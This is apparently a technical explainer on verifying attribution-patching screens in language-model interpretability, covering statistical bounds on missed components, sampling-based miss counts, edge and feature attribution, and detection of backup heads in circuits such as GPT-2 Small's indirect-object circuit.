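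### Why there is no correction for multiple tests

Running a million tests usually requires a stricter significance level. If a researcher tested a million useless components for a nonzero effect at the 1% level, about 10,000 would look significant by chance. The diagnostic avoids this problem because the researcher can claim that no component reaches $\theta$ only after rejecting the null hypothesis for every one.

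Suppose the claim is false because one component, H, has an effect of at least $\theta$. The researcher can make the claim only by rejecting the null hypothesis for H, which this test does at most 1% of the time. Testing the other 999,999 components can't raise the probability of a false claim and may lower it, since failing to reject the null hypothesis for any one of them also blocks the claim.

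Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. *Familial inference* (2022) credits Roger Berger with proving in 1982 that the overall error rate is no higher than the rate for each separate test. The overall rate can be much lower. *Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)* (2021) gives the example of two independent tests at level $\alpha$ whose null hypotheses are both true. The probability of wrongly rejecting both is $\alpha^2$.

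The bound depends on whichever component has the largest random fluctuation, so it gets looser as the number of components grows, but it is still valid at the stated confidence level.

### A worked bound for a million components

Suppose the remainder has a million components with effects close to zero. The researcher patches random subsets 10,000 times with $p = 0.03$, and the outcomes have a standard deviation of 0.1. Each run patches about 30,000 components, and each component is in about 300 runs and absent from 9,700. The standard error is

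$$0.1 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{300} + \frac{1}{9700}} = 0.0059$$

By chance alone, the largest difference among a million such components will be about 5 standard errors, or 0.029. Adding 2.34 standard errors, or 0.014, gives a 99% bound of about 0.043. With 27,776 components instead of a million, the bound would be about 0.038, so it depends little on the size of the remainder.

The number of runs matters much more. The standard error shrinks with the square root of $m$, so halving the bound takes four times as many runs.

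| Runs | Times each component is patched | 99% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 75 | 0.086 |
| 10,000 | 300 | 0.043 |
| 40,000 | 1,200 | 0.021 |
| 160,000 | 4,800 | 0.011 |

A few hundred trial runs are enough to estimate $\sigma$ and plan the rest. For a remainder of about a million components, reaching a 99% bound of $\theta$ takes roughly

$$m \approx \frac{53\,\sigma^2}{p(1-p)\,\theta^2}$$

runs. In the example, a bound of 0.02 would take about 46,000.

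Raising $p$ puts each component in more subsets, but it also makes the subsets larger and their outcomes noisier. With a single prompt pair and additive effects, these two changes cancel exactly, and the squared standard error is $\sum_n I(n)^2/m$. With many pairs, a larger $p$ increases the standard error, because the total effect of a larger subset varies more between pairs.

All these figures assume that the screen missed no important component. If the remainder contained a component with an effect of 0.30, the bound after 10,000 runs would be about 0.31, and further runs would bring it closer to 0.30 but not reliably below it. That component would also be easy to identify, because its difference would be about 50 standard errors from zero. The researcher could then patch it alone to confirm its effect, move it to the verified list and recalculate the bound for the rest. The old runs can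 be reused for this, but new ones are safer, because otherwise the researcher would be using the same data to choose which component to remove and to set the bound for the rest.

### The results on Pythia-12B

Kramár and colleagues tried the diagnostic on Pythia-12B, setting aside the 1,024 components that AtP\* ranked highest. They calculated bounds at 90%, 99% and 99.9% confidence for increasing numbers of runs, and compared them with the true effects of the remaining components.

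On a single prompt pair, AtP\* had missed a component with a large effect, and the diagnostic found it reasonably early. On a larger set of pairs, AtP\* had no large misses, and the bound kept falling with more runs. The diagnostic worked as intended in both cases, but two demonstrations can't show how often a 99% bound fails.

The diagnostic's compute is easier to justify with many prompt pairs. Verifying 1,024 components on all 120 indirect-object pairs takes 122,880 forward passes. Each run of the diagnostic uses only one pair, so 10,000 runs would add about 8%. With a single pair, verification would take only 1,024 passes, and the same 10,000 runs would take nearly ten times as many.

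Whether the diagnostic is worthwhile depends on how many components remain unpatched. In the earlier budget for Pythia-12B, 28,800 attention components could have an effect on one short prompt pair, which leaves 27,776 after the top 1,024. Patching all of these takes 27,776 passes and gives exact answers with no statistical assumptions, so it isn't worth using 10,000 passes to get only a bound. For the 2.9 million neurons on the city prompt, 10,000 passes is about 0.3% of an exhaustive sweep, so the diagnostic makes much more sense.

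With many pairs, the bound applies to the signed average effect, so the diagnostic won't flag a component whose positive and negative effects cancel across pairs.

### When components interact

The weakest assumption is that effects add. As with ranking by subset sampling, pairwise interactions bias the estimate. A run that patches $n$ also patches each other component $n'$ with probability $p$, which adds their interaction $\sigma_{nn'}$, the extra change in the metric from patching both. The expected difference is therefore

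$$\mathbb{E}[D_n] = I(n) + p\sum_{n' \neq n} \sigma_{nn'}$$

Suppose a missed component has a true effect of 0.20 and its interactions with the rest of the remainder sum to −5.0. With $p = 0.03$, the expected difference is only 0.05. The diagnostic could give a bound of about 0.07, below the true effect, and extra runs would make the error worse by moving the bound closer to 0.05. Interactions in the other direction are less harmful because they make the component look more important than it is, and patching it alone will show this.

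Interactions can be large in real models. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) patched groups of attention heads in GPT-2 Small on 1,000 indirect-object prompt pairs. Patching the 26 heads of the known circuit lowered the logit difference between the correct and wrong names by 4.75, and patching the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44. If these effects were additive, patching all 144 heads would have lowered it by 6.19, but it fell by only 3.68, less than when the circuit alone was patched. The other 118 heads therefore raised the logit difference when the circuit was intact but lowered it when the circuit was patched.

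This test is harsher than the diagnostic's normal use, because the researcher patches only 1% to 3% of the remainder in each run and would normally have set the strongest heads aside. Interactions between those heads and the remainder therefore don't enter the sum. The pairwise interactions that Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured give a better idea of scale. They paired four heads that suppress attention to the repeated name with nine heads that supply them with information, and all 36 interactions were negative, ranging from −0.004 to −0.503. Even if one of the four heads had an interaction of −0.503 with each of its nine suppliers, the bias at $p = 0.03$ would be about −0.14. That is small beside a major head's effect but several times larger than a bound of 0.043. Tiny interactions with tens of thousands of partners could add up to a similar bias if most had the same sign.

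Groups of three or more components can also have interactions of their own, as Vaidvanathan and colleagues show with a general formula for the effect of patching a set. Three-way interactions add a bias proportional to $p^2$. This bias shrinks quickly as $p$ falls, but a large remainder contains very many groups of three.

A researcher can check for pairwise bias by running the diagnostic at two inclusion probabilities. In the example, the expected difference would be 0.15 at $p = 0.01$ and 0.05 at $p = 0.03$. If the bias is proportional to $p$, the two results give the unbiased effect:

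$$I(n) \approx \frac{3D_n^{(0.01)} - D_n^{(0.03)}}{2}$$

Here the combined estimate is (0.45 − 0.05) / 2 = 0.20, the true value. Its standard error is about 1.6 times that of either single estimate, if the two are equally precise. A researcher who can run only one setting should use the smaller $p$, which reduces the bias by two thirds without making the estimates noisier, provided there are enough runs to patch each component a few hundred times.

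### Rare effects, repeated looks and a slip in the variance

Welch's test assumes that the averages are roughly normally distributed. Kramár and colleagues inspected the outcomes and found that they tended to be close to normal and not skewed, as one would expect from the sum of many small effects. They suggest that a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the recorded runs, may be more reliable.

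The approximation is most likely to fail for components that matter on only a few prompts. Suppose a missed component changes the metric by 6.0 on 1% of prompt pairs and has no effect on the rest, for an average of 0.06. If 300 runs patch it, the chance that none of them uses one of those pairs is 4.9%. The component would then look inert, and the diagnostic would give the usual bound of about 0.043, which is below the true average. The 99% bound would therefore fail about 5% of the time for this component. Bootstrapping wouldn't help, because resampling runs that never showed the effect can't reveal it. More runs would help. With 600 runs that patch the component, the chance of missing the effect entirely falls to 0.24%.

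Checking the bound repeatedly and stopping as soon as it drops below a target is also a problem, because at each check an unlucky fluctuation could hide a real miss. With five checks at the 1% level, the chance of at least one failure could be as high as 5%. The simplest fix is to decide on five checks in advance and run each at the 0.2% level. In the worked example, this raises the final bound only from 0.043 to 0.046. Other methods remain valid however often the researcher checks.

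The published pseudocode also has an apparent slip in the standard deviation, which it gives as the square root of

$$\frac{\sum_i x_i^2 - \bar{x}^2}{c - 1}$$

where the $x_i$ are the outcomes in one group of runs, $\bar{x}$ is their average and $c$ is their number. The usual formula subtracts $c\,\bar{x}^2$. Without the factor of $c$, the result is close to the typical size of the outcomes, not their spread around the average. If 300 outcomes have an average of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the printed formula gives 0.22. In the worked example, this would raise the bound from 0.043 to about 0.06. The slip makes no practical difference when the average outcome is close to zero, and otherwise it makes the bound too loose, never too tight. If it was also in the code behind the Pythia results, the published bounds are wider than they needed to be but no less safe. Anyone implementing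 the method should use the usual formula.

### The size of a miss is not the number of misses

The diagnostic limits how large any single missed effect can be, but not how many effects are missed. In the worked example, adding a hundred components with effects of 0.015 would barely raise the bound of 0.043, because their estimates would be hard to distinguish from the chance fluctuations of the other million. Yet if the hundred effects had the same sign and added up, they would change the metric by 1.5, half of the 3.0 logit difference in the "Mary" and "John" example.

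The same runs provide some information about this total because, if effects add, the average change across all runs is $p$ times the summed effect of the unverified components. An average change of −0.045 at $p = 0.03$ would point to a combined effect of −1.5, with a standard error of about 0.03 over 10,000 runs. A large total with a low bound on any single effect means that the unverified components matter collectively, even though none matters much alone. A total near zero is harder to interpret, because positive and negative effects may have cancelled.

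## Estimating how many important components were missed

Even if no unverified component has a very large effect, many could still be moderately important. To estimate how many, the researcher sets a threshold for how large an effect counts as important, then draws unverified components at random and patches them one at a time. The fewer that reach the threshold, the fewer important components are likely to remain among those not yet patched. Because patching measures each drawn component's effect exactly, this check doesn't need to assume that effects add, as subset sampling does.

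Counting misses this way is an application of standard statistics, not an established method in interpretability research.

### When the sample contains no hits

Suppose $K$ of the $N$ components in the remainder are important, and the researcher patches $m$ of them at random. The probability of finding no hits is

$$\frac{\binom{N-K}{m}}{\binom{N}{m}} \leq \left(1 - \frac{K}{N}\right)^m$$

The 95% upper limit on the missed share is the value of $K/N$ at which the right side equals 5%. Since $\ln 20$ is about 3, the limit is about $3/m$. If 1,000 draws find no important component, the limit is about 0.3% of the remainder, or about 300 missed components in a remainder of 100,000.

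The table uses the exact probability, which gives slightly lower limits because the researcher never draws the same component twice.

| Draws from 100,000, with no hits | Misses still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 297 |
| 3,000 | 98 |
| 10,000 | 28 |
| 24,000 | 10 |
| 50,000 | 4 |
| 95,000 | 0 |

Showing that at most 10 misses remain takes about 24,000 draws without a hit, almost a quarter of the remainder. At the speeds measured on Gemma-2-9B, that would take 2 to 4 minutes for one prompt pair, while patching all 100,000 components would take 7 to 15 minutes and leave no uncertainty. Sampling makes more sense for larger remainders or many prompt pairs, but the limits are then weaker. For the 2.9 million neurons in the Pythia-12B example, 10,000 draws without a hit would still allow up to about 880 misses.

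The remainder should again leave out positions where the two prompts are still identical. In the Pythia indirect-object example, including them would roughly triple the remainder, so 1,000 draws without a hit would be consistent with up to about 250 missed components instead of about 80.

### When the sample contains hits

If the sample contains $k$ hits, the researcher needs the probability of finding $k$ or fewer, which comes from the hypergeometric distribution:

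$$P(X \leq k) = \sum_{x=0}^{k} \frac{\binom{K}{x}\binom{N-K}{m-x}}{\binom{N}{m}}$$

The upper limit is the largest $K$ for which this probability is above 5%. If 1,000 draws from 100,000 components include two hits, the estimate is about 200 important components, but the upper limit is about 625. For small samples, the 3 in the $3/m$ rule becomes 4.7 for one hit, 6.3 for two and 7.8 for three. George (2024), in *Hypergeometric Distribution Revisited*, gives formulas for confidence intervals and the sample sizes they require.

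A sample is likely to include a hit even when few important components were missed. If only five remain, a sample of 24,000 will include at least one of them about 75% of the time. To show that at most 10 important components were missed while allowing for one hit, the researcher would need to plan for about 36,400 draws.

Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020), in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, use this test on a very similar problem. Software ranks scientific papers by their likely relevance, people read from the top, and a random sample of the unread papers then tests whether the reviewers have found enough of the relevant ones. If the reviewers have found $F$ relevant papers and want to find a share $\tau$ of the total, the test must rule out

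$$K_{\text{fail}} = \left\lfloor \frac{F}{\tau} - F \right\rfloor + 1$$

or more relevant papers among those left when sampling began. This version is for a sample without hits.

The fewer important components there are, the harder it is to show that the screen found nearly all of them. If the target is 95% and the screen found 190, the researcher must rule out 11 or more misses, which takes about 24,000 draws from 100,000. If it found only 38, the researcher must rule out three or more misses, which takes about 63,000 draws.

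Callaghan and Müller-Hansen also tested stopping after a long run of irrelevant papers. In simulations on completed reviews, stopping after 50 in a row missed the 95% target in 39% of cases, compared with 3.3% for the random-sample test. However, the random-sample test saved less work, an average of 15% compared with 41%.

### The elusion test in document review

Lawyers use the same check when software or keyword searches select documents for a court case. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) defines elusion as the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant. An elusion test estimates this share by having people read a random sample of those documents.

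According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), a sample of 2,399 documents became customary because it gives a margin of error of two percentage points at 95% confidence. That margin applies when about half the documents are relevant, so it is little use for estimating rare misses. With 100,000 components, two percentage points would be 2,000 components, but finding no important ones in a sample of 2,399 would limit the misses to about 120.

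A 2023 patent case shows that a low elusion rate can be misleading. Favro's *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute Re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms* describes a sample of 2,397 documents from the 590,706 that the searches had left out. Two were relevant, an elusion rate of 0.08%. This suggests that the searches missed about 500 relevant documents, with a 95% upper limit of about 1,550. A new keyword search then found 28 relevant documents, none of which had been in the sample.

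Favro, the official the court appointed to settle the dispute, questioned the test's reliability because of this. But the sample covered only 0.4% of the documents, so it had about an 89% chance of missing all 28. A small random sample can put an upper limit on the number of misses, but it is a poor way to find them. A targeted search is better for finding them. The equivalent in attribution patching is to verify the top-ranked components from a second method, such as RelP.

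### Sampling by rank group

Misses are probably more common just below the verification cutoff than at the bottom of the ranking, so it can help to sample more heavily from the higher-ranked unverified components. Zhang and colleagues also sample by rank group, but they draw equally from each group to estimate a typical error.

Suppose a remainder of 100,000 contains 20 important components, all among the next 10,000 in the ranking. A simple random sample of 20,000 would find about four of them, and up to 39 others could remain. If the researcher instead patched all of the next 10,000 and a random 10,000 of the other 90,000, they would find all 20, and the upper bound on the number still missed would fall to 25.

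The split helps only if the ranking is informative. If there were no misses, the simple random sample would give a limit of 13, but the split sample would still give 25.

If the researcher samples from two groups without testing either in full, each group needs its own upper limit at 97.5% confidence so that the sum of the limits holds with 95% confidence. This raises the 3 in the $3/m$ rule to 3.7. The researcher can also group components by where the estimate is known to be weak, such as keys in heads with saturated attention, if the groups are defined before the sample is drawn.

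### Reading a count from subset-sampling data

The runs that bound the largest miss also give an upper limit on each component's effect, $|D_n| + t\,\text{SE}_n$. If all these limits hold at once, every component whose true effect reaches the threshold has an upper limit at or above it, so the number of misses is at most the number of upper limits at or above the threshold.

The simplest way to make a million limits all hold at once with 95% confidence is to divide the 5% error rate by a million. In the earlier example of 10,000 runs on a million components, each one-sided limit uses Student's t-distribution with about 320 degrees of freedom, so $t$ rises to about 5.45 (a normal distribution would give 5.33). This adds about 0.032 to each estimate. A few unimportant components would exceed a threshold of 0.06 by chance, and more than 2,000 would exceed a threshold of 0.05.

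A less wasteful test is possible if the researcher decides in advance to test for at most $r$ misses. Each component then needs an error rate of only $0.05/(r+1)$. The researcher makes the claim if no more than $r$ upper limits reach the threshold. If there are really $K > r$ misses, the claim requires at least $K - r$ of their limits to fail. The probability of that is at most

$$\frac{K}{K-r} \times \frac{0.05}{r+1} \leq 0.05$$

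For $r = 10$, $t$ is only about 2.6. If five of the million components had effects of 0.10, the 10,000 runs would usually be enough to show that at most ten had effects of 0.05 or more. Patching components one at a time would take about 238,000 draws to show this, even if none of those draws found such a component. But interactions can make this limit on the count too low, just as they can make the bound on the largest miss too low. Patching the flagged components individually doesn't correct this, because it only removes false alarms.

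### The danger of stopping when the result looks good

Like the bound on the largest miss, the $3/m$ rule assumes a single planned test. Suppose 300 misses remain among 100,000 components. A sample of 1,000 has nearly a 5% chance of containing none of them. If the researcher responds to each sample that contains a miss by verifying a few more candidates and drawing a new sample, the chance of drawing a sample with no misses within five attempts is about 22%, assuming the extra verification removes few of the misses. *Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing* (Dimm, 2017) warns against repeating a test until it passes and instead plans several stages with limits that control the total error rate.

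Lewis and colleagues avoid the problem by drawing the sample before the main review. In attribution patching, researchers could patch components at random from the whole model until they had found 14 important ones, then look up their positions in the ranking. Verifying every component down to the lowest-ranked of the 14 would cover at least 80% of all important components with 95% confidence, because $0.8^{14}$ is about 0.044. If 200 of 100,000 components were important, finding 14 would take about 7,000 draws.

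Another solution is to use limits that stay valid however often the researcher checks them. *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) starts with a prior distribution over the number of hits in the population and updates it after each draw. For 95% confidence, the method keeps every number whose prior probability is less than 20 times its updated probability.

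If 1,000 draws from 100,000 components turn up no important ones, a uniform prior gives an upper limit of about 980 misses. With a prior mean of one important component in 1,000, the limit is about 366, not much above the 297 for a single planned test. A bad prior makes the limit looser, but the limit remains valid as long as the researcher chooses the prior before seeing any results.

### Certified Interventional Fidelity

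*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) applies limits of this kind to interpretability experiments. The method gives a 95% confidence interval for the average of a score between 0 and 1, such as how much of the model's original behaviour returns after a patch, over a stated range of inputs and interventions. For each possible average, it tracks an imaginary gambler who bets against that value, and rules the value out once the gambler's money has grown 20-fold. The interval is valid no matter when the researcher stops collecting data.

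On indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, the method needed 102 samples to certify that a 13-head circuit restored at least 90% of the behaviour on average. A simpler method that doesn't account for how much the scores vary needed 1,875.

Asiaee doesn't count screening misses, but the method could put an upper limit on their share if each randomly drawn component scored 1 for a hit and 0 otherwise. After $m$ draws without a hit, that limit would be about $6/m$, twice the limit from a single planned test, because the method caps the size of each bet. Similarly, in Asiaee's results for two networks that always agreed, the method needed 64 samples to certify a disagreement rate below 10%, while a planned sample of 29 would have been enough.

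The method also allows adaptive sampling, which samples likely failures more often and reweights the results to keep the average unbiased. Asiaee compared uniform sampling with two adaptive samplers, one that used fixed weights and one that learned from earlier failures, on simplified versions of a small image classifier. The table gives the median number of samples over five runs.

| Task | Uniform | Fixed weights | Learned from failures |
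|---|---|---|---|
| Show that a poor simplification agrees less than 70% of the time | 88 | 201 | 118 |
| Show that a good one agrees at least 90% of the time | 1,217 | 1,708 | 3,800 |

Asiaee concludes that learning from failures helps find them but slows certification. The results support the second claim better than the first. The learning sampler beat uniform sampling in three of five runs on the poor simplification, but its median was higher. Uniform sampling within each group is the safer choice for limiting the number of misses.

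### Which check answers which question

The random sample can also estimate how much of the total effect the screen missed. Suppose the absolute effects of the verified components sum to 80, and 1,000 components drawn at random from the remaining 100,000 have a mean absolute effect of 0.0002 with a standard deviation of 0.0008. The absolute effects of the remaining components then sum to about 20, with a 95% margin of error of about 5, so the screen missed roughly 16% to 24% of the total. This interval can be too narrow if a few components have very large effects.

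| Question | Check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How large could the largest miss be? | Patch random subsets and bound every component's effect | Interactions can hide a large effect |
| How many important components were missed? | Patch a random sample one at a time | Showing that only a few remain takes many draws |
| How many were missed, with fewer runs? | Count the upper limits from subset sampling that reach the threshold | Interactions can make the count too low |
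| What share of the total effect was missed? | Average the absolute effects in a random sample | A few very large effects can make the interval unreliable |

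## Moving from single components to connections, features and circuits

To learn how important components work together, researchers look for a circuit, a set of components and connections that together produce a behaviour. A connection, or edge, runs from one component's output to a later component's input. Researchers can screen and verify connections much as they do components, but there are far more of them. Measuring the parts of a circuit one at a time also can't show whether they produce the behaviour as a group.

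### Estimating every connection at once

To measure a connection exactly, a researcher changes only what the later component receives from the earlier one. Suppose the connection runs from component $u$ to component $v$. The researcher replaces $u$'s contribution to $v$'s input with its value from the contrasting prompt, leaves the rest of that input unchanged, recomputes $v$, and lets the later layers respond. Each connection needs its own run. Edge attribution patching estimates them all together:

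$$\hat{I}(u \to v) = \Delta r_u \cdot g_v$$

Here $\Delta r_u$ is the difference between the two prompts in what $u$ adds to the residual stream, and $g_v$ is the gradient of the metric with respect to $v$'s input. If $\Delta r_u$ is (0.5, −0.2) and $g_v$ is (2.0, 1.0), the estimate is 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8. Because $v$'s input is a sum of earlier contributions, every connection into $v$ has the same gradient, so one backward pass is enough.

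A component's estimate is the sum of the estimates for all its outgoing connections. If $u$ has one other outgoing connection, with an estimate of −0.75, $u$ scores only 0.05, even though both connections rank high.

Kramár and colleagues leave gradient dropping out of their recommended method for connections because scoring connections separately already exposes many of the effects that cancel. Gradient dropping would also multiply the number of dot products by 18.5 in Pythia-12B, even after reusing intermediate results. A connection into a component $u$ can still score near zero because $u$'s onward effects cancel, so a researcher who finds large opposing connections out of a component should also measure the connections into it.

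They keep the query-key correction, which multiplies the number of dot products for connections into queries and keys by about 8 on a 15-token prompt.

### Why the cost grows with the square

Every component can connect to nearly every later one, so doubling the number of components roughly quadruples the number of connections. With $N$ components at each of $T$ positions, $L$ layers and a residual stream of $d$ numbers, the dot products take about

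$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,d\,T\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{L}\right)N^2$$

multiplications. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads and 12 MLP layers. Counting each head's query, key and value inputs separately, and including the token embedding and the final output, it has 32,491 connections. That is a trivial number of dot products.

Pythia-12B has about 264 billion connections between single neurons in different layers. Estimating them at one token position takes more than 100,000 times as many multiplications as running the model on one token. If layer normalisation is frozen, multiplying the weight matrices together in advance reduces each connection to one multiplication per token, but storing the results would take 35 times as much memory as the MLP weights. Kramár and colleagues suggest looking for ways to find only the largest estimates.

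A simpler approach is to screen and verify components first, then study only the connections among those that matter. A list of 100 verified components has at most 4,950 connections. If patching a connection takes as long as patching a neuron did in Gemma-2-9B, measuring them all exactly would take less than a minute per prompt pair. This approach would miss connections through components that the first screen missed.

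### Poor estimates can still recover a circuit

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced edge attribution patching as a way to find circuits. They scored every connection, kept the highest-ranked ones and compared the result with circuits that earlier researchers had found by hand. Their main baseline was ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery), which removes connections one at a time and uses activation patching to check each removal. Edge attribution patching recovered the known circuit better than ACDC on two of three tasks, with far fewer runs.

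Its estimates were not very accurate, though. On a task that involves completing Python documentation, a linear fit on the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the measured effects ($R^2 = 0.27$). The slope of 0.531 doesn't show that the estimates were about twice too large, as Syed and colleagues took it to. An $R^2$ of 0.27 is a correlation of 0.52, so a slope of 0.531 means that the estimates and the measured effects had almost the same spread, and scatter alone would produce a slope of about a half. The worst overestimates they examined all involved connections from the token embedding, another place where straight lines between activations may mean little.

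Weak correlation and good recovery are compatible because finding a circuit requires only that its connections rank above the others. In an invented example, three of ten connections belong to the circuit:

| Connection | Estimate | True effect |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| The other seven | 0 | 0 |

The $R^2$ is 0.27, but the connections with the top three estimates are the right ones. The estimates would be useless for identifying which of the three matters most.

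Syed and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits found by hand, which they use for comparison, are imperfect, so a method can lose points for finding a real connection that people overlooked.

In their experiments, running ACDC on only the connections that survived the attribution screen gave better results than attribution alone. However, the metric ACDC often uses, KL divergence, causes a problem for attribution patching. It measures how far the patched model's output probabilities have moved from the original ones. On the unmodified run it is at its minimum, zero, so its gradient is also zero and attribution patching gives every connection a score of zero.

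### Screening before learning a circuit

Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, replaced the second stage with edge pruning, which gives each connection an adjustable weight between 0 and 1. Training adjusts these weights to switch off most connections while keeping the network's output close to the full model's. Because edge pruning removes many connections together, it can account for interactions that are missed when each connection is scored separately.

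They first discarded only the connections with very low attribution scores, then ran edge pruning on the rest. They tested this on indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, where each method removed about 94% of connections.

| Method | Accuracy | Logit difference | KL divergence | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution only | 0.698 | 3.13 | not given | 4 |
| Edge pruning only | 0.772 | 3.48 | 0.190 | 2,921 |
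| Attribution, then pruning | 0.759 | 3.42 | 0.188 | 1,579 |

The hybrid took 46% less time than edge pruning, and its circuit was nearly as faithful, meaning it reproduced the full model's behaviour about as well. The hybrid also kept four S-inhibition heads, which stop later heads from choosing the repeated name. Attribution alone dropped some of these heads at the same circuit size. Syed and colleagues had already found that scores for connections from such heads centred on zero. A strict attribution cutoff therefore risks removing parts that matter mainly in combination with others.

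The evidence comes from one task and one small model, and Gu and colleagues hadn't tuned the cutoff. They also used the attribution scores to set the starting weights for pruning, so the experiment doesn't separate the time saved by the smaller search from the time saved by the better starting point.

### Screening learned features

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so many researchers train a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of learned features, only a few of which are active at once. There are usually far more features than neurons, but patching a feature that is inactive on both prompts has no effect. Kramár and colleagues cite autoencoders with 10 to 20 active features per token for a layer of 500 neurons. That is 25 to 50 times fewer candidates on one prompt, and including the features active only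 on the other prompt at most doubles the number. Exact patching of every active feature may therefore be practical.

Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, screened features in cross-layer transcoders, which replace a model's MLPs with features that can each write to several later layers. A feature's score at a token position adds up the familiar dot product over all the places it writes to:

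$$\hat{I}(f) = \sum_s \left(\Delta a_f\, W_f^{(s)}\right) \cdot g_s$$

Here $\Delta a_f$ is the change in the feature's activation, $W_f^{(s)}$ is the vector the feature writes at place $s$, and $g_s$ is the gradient at $s$. In Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B, the 100 highest-scoring features on each prompt reproduced the original output about as well as 4,000 random active features.

In larger circuits, ranking features by exact single-feature patching did worse than ranking them by gradient scores. On indirect object identification in Llama, the two rankings were close at 50 features per prompt, with KL divergences of 1.26 for exact patching and 1.33 for gradients. At 200 features, the divergences were 1.22 and 0.85. Only about 255 features per prompt had any measurable effect alone, so exact patching couldn't rank the rest. Chen and colleagues attribute this to redundancy between features.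 Rounding may also have contributed, since other features compensating for a patched one would rarely cancel its effect exactly.

They therefore added a pair test. For each feature near the cutoff, they sampled eight features from the top of the list and measured how much each pair restored beyond the sum of the two features' separate effects. Features whose pairs exceeded that sum moved up the list. On indirect object identification, 50 features chosen this way performed as well as about 75 chosen by gradient score alone, but the advantage disappeared in circuits of 400 or more features. Even with the pair test, 50 features recovered only 30% to 34% of the model's logit difference.

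### When both single effects are zero

Suppose components A and B carry the same information and either alone is enough. Let $a$ and $b$ be 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the contrasting prompt, and let the metric be $2(a + b - ab)$.

| Replaced in the clean run | Metric | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | none |
| A | 2 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | −2 |

The gradient for A is $2(1-b)$, which is also zero. The estimate matches the measurement, and A appears irrelevant by both. Patching every component one at a time would also miss the pair.

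Denoising finds both components, because restoring either one raises the metric to 2. Vaidvanathan and colleagues compared the two directions in GPT-2 Small, using contrasting prompts with three unrelated names. Head L9H9, which copies the right name to the output, had an effect of 2.58 under denoising but only 0.29 under noising, so its rank fell from 1st to 12th. Four heads with a similar role ranked between 4th and 12th under denoising, but between 15th and 128th under noising. Nine heads that detect repetition or pass on information about it ranked between 19th and 139th under denoising, but all nine were in the top 26 under noising.

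The choice of prompts also matters. When the contrasting prompt only swapped the two names, the correlation between the rankings for the two directions was 0.92 instead of 0.51, but noising ranked four of the nine heads outside the top 26. Agreement between the two directions is therefore weak evidence that the list is complete.

### Removing the known heads and screening again

A more direct way to find a backup is to disable the component it backs up. In the example, replacing B has no effect in the intact model but has an effect of −2 after A is replaced.

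Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, applied this to the three heads in GPT-2 Small that copy the right name. Setting their outputs to zero changed a logit difference of 2.57 by only 0.28, because other heads compensated. Removing them together with eight known backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. Gong and colleagues scored each remaining head $u$ by how much its effect grew after they removed the main set $S$:

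$$\text{growth}(u) = E(u \mid S \text{ removed}) - E(u \mid S \text{ intact})$$

Here $E$ is the size of the change in the model's output. Subtracting the effect in the intact model keeps heads that always matter from outranking the backups. They also proved that activations, gradients and single effects in the intact model can all fail to distinguish a completely dormant backup from a useless component.

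The table shows the probability that each ranking places a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Ranking | Score |
|---|---|
| Exact single removal, intact model | 0.603 |
| Attribution patching, intact model | 0.650 |
| Gradient dropping, intact model | 0.665 |
| Gradient estimate after removing the main heads | 0.767 |
| Growth in the AtP\* estimate | 0.938 |
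| Growth in the exact effect | 0.941 |

The gradient version did almost as well as the exact one, so a researcher can look for backups with a second screen that takes little compute. Plain attribution patching would need one more forward pass, with the main set replaced, and one more backward pass. The researcher would then verify the components whose estimates grew most, again with the main set replaced.

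The score depends on which heads a researcher removes. Gong and colleagues tried 16 other sets of three heads that did similar damage, and the average score fell to 0.40. A researcher also shouldn't remove the whole verified list at once, because it may include earlier heads that the backups depend on. Removing small groups with a common role, such as the late heads that write the answer, is safer.

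Whether a head counts as a backup can also depend on what replaces the missing activations. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues used activations from the contrasting prompt instead of zeros, three of the documented backups had about the same effect with or without the main heads. Without those heads, the effect of another backup, L10H2, grew from 0.05 to 0.31, and L11H2 switched from hurting the right answer by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24.

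### Lists that change with the prompts

If a circuit is made of a fixed number of top-scoring components, small changes in score can produce a different circuit. Méloux and colleagues found large differences between circuits after resampling the prompts, paraphrasing them or changing the search settings. They recommend repeating the whole procedure on resampled data and reporting how much the results overlap.

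How consistent a circuit is across examples depends heavily on the size of its components. Li and Subramani extracted circuits for 1,000 examples of each task and measured what share of a typical circuit consisted of units that appeared in at least half of the examples. With integrated gradients, the median was 88.6% for heads and whole MLP layers but only 3.9% for neurons. The coarse circuits were consistent largely because they contained parts that many tasks use. Removing a task's own coarse circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit, compared with 29.4 points for neuron circuits. Sparse features in Gemma-2-2B behaved much like neurons. So a stable list of heads may describe parts that the model uses for many tasks, and a list of neurons found on a few prompts may not apply to other prompts.

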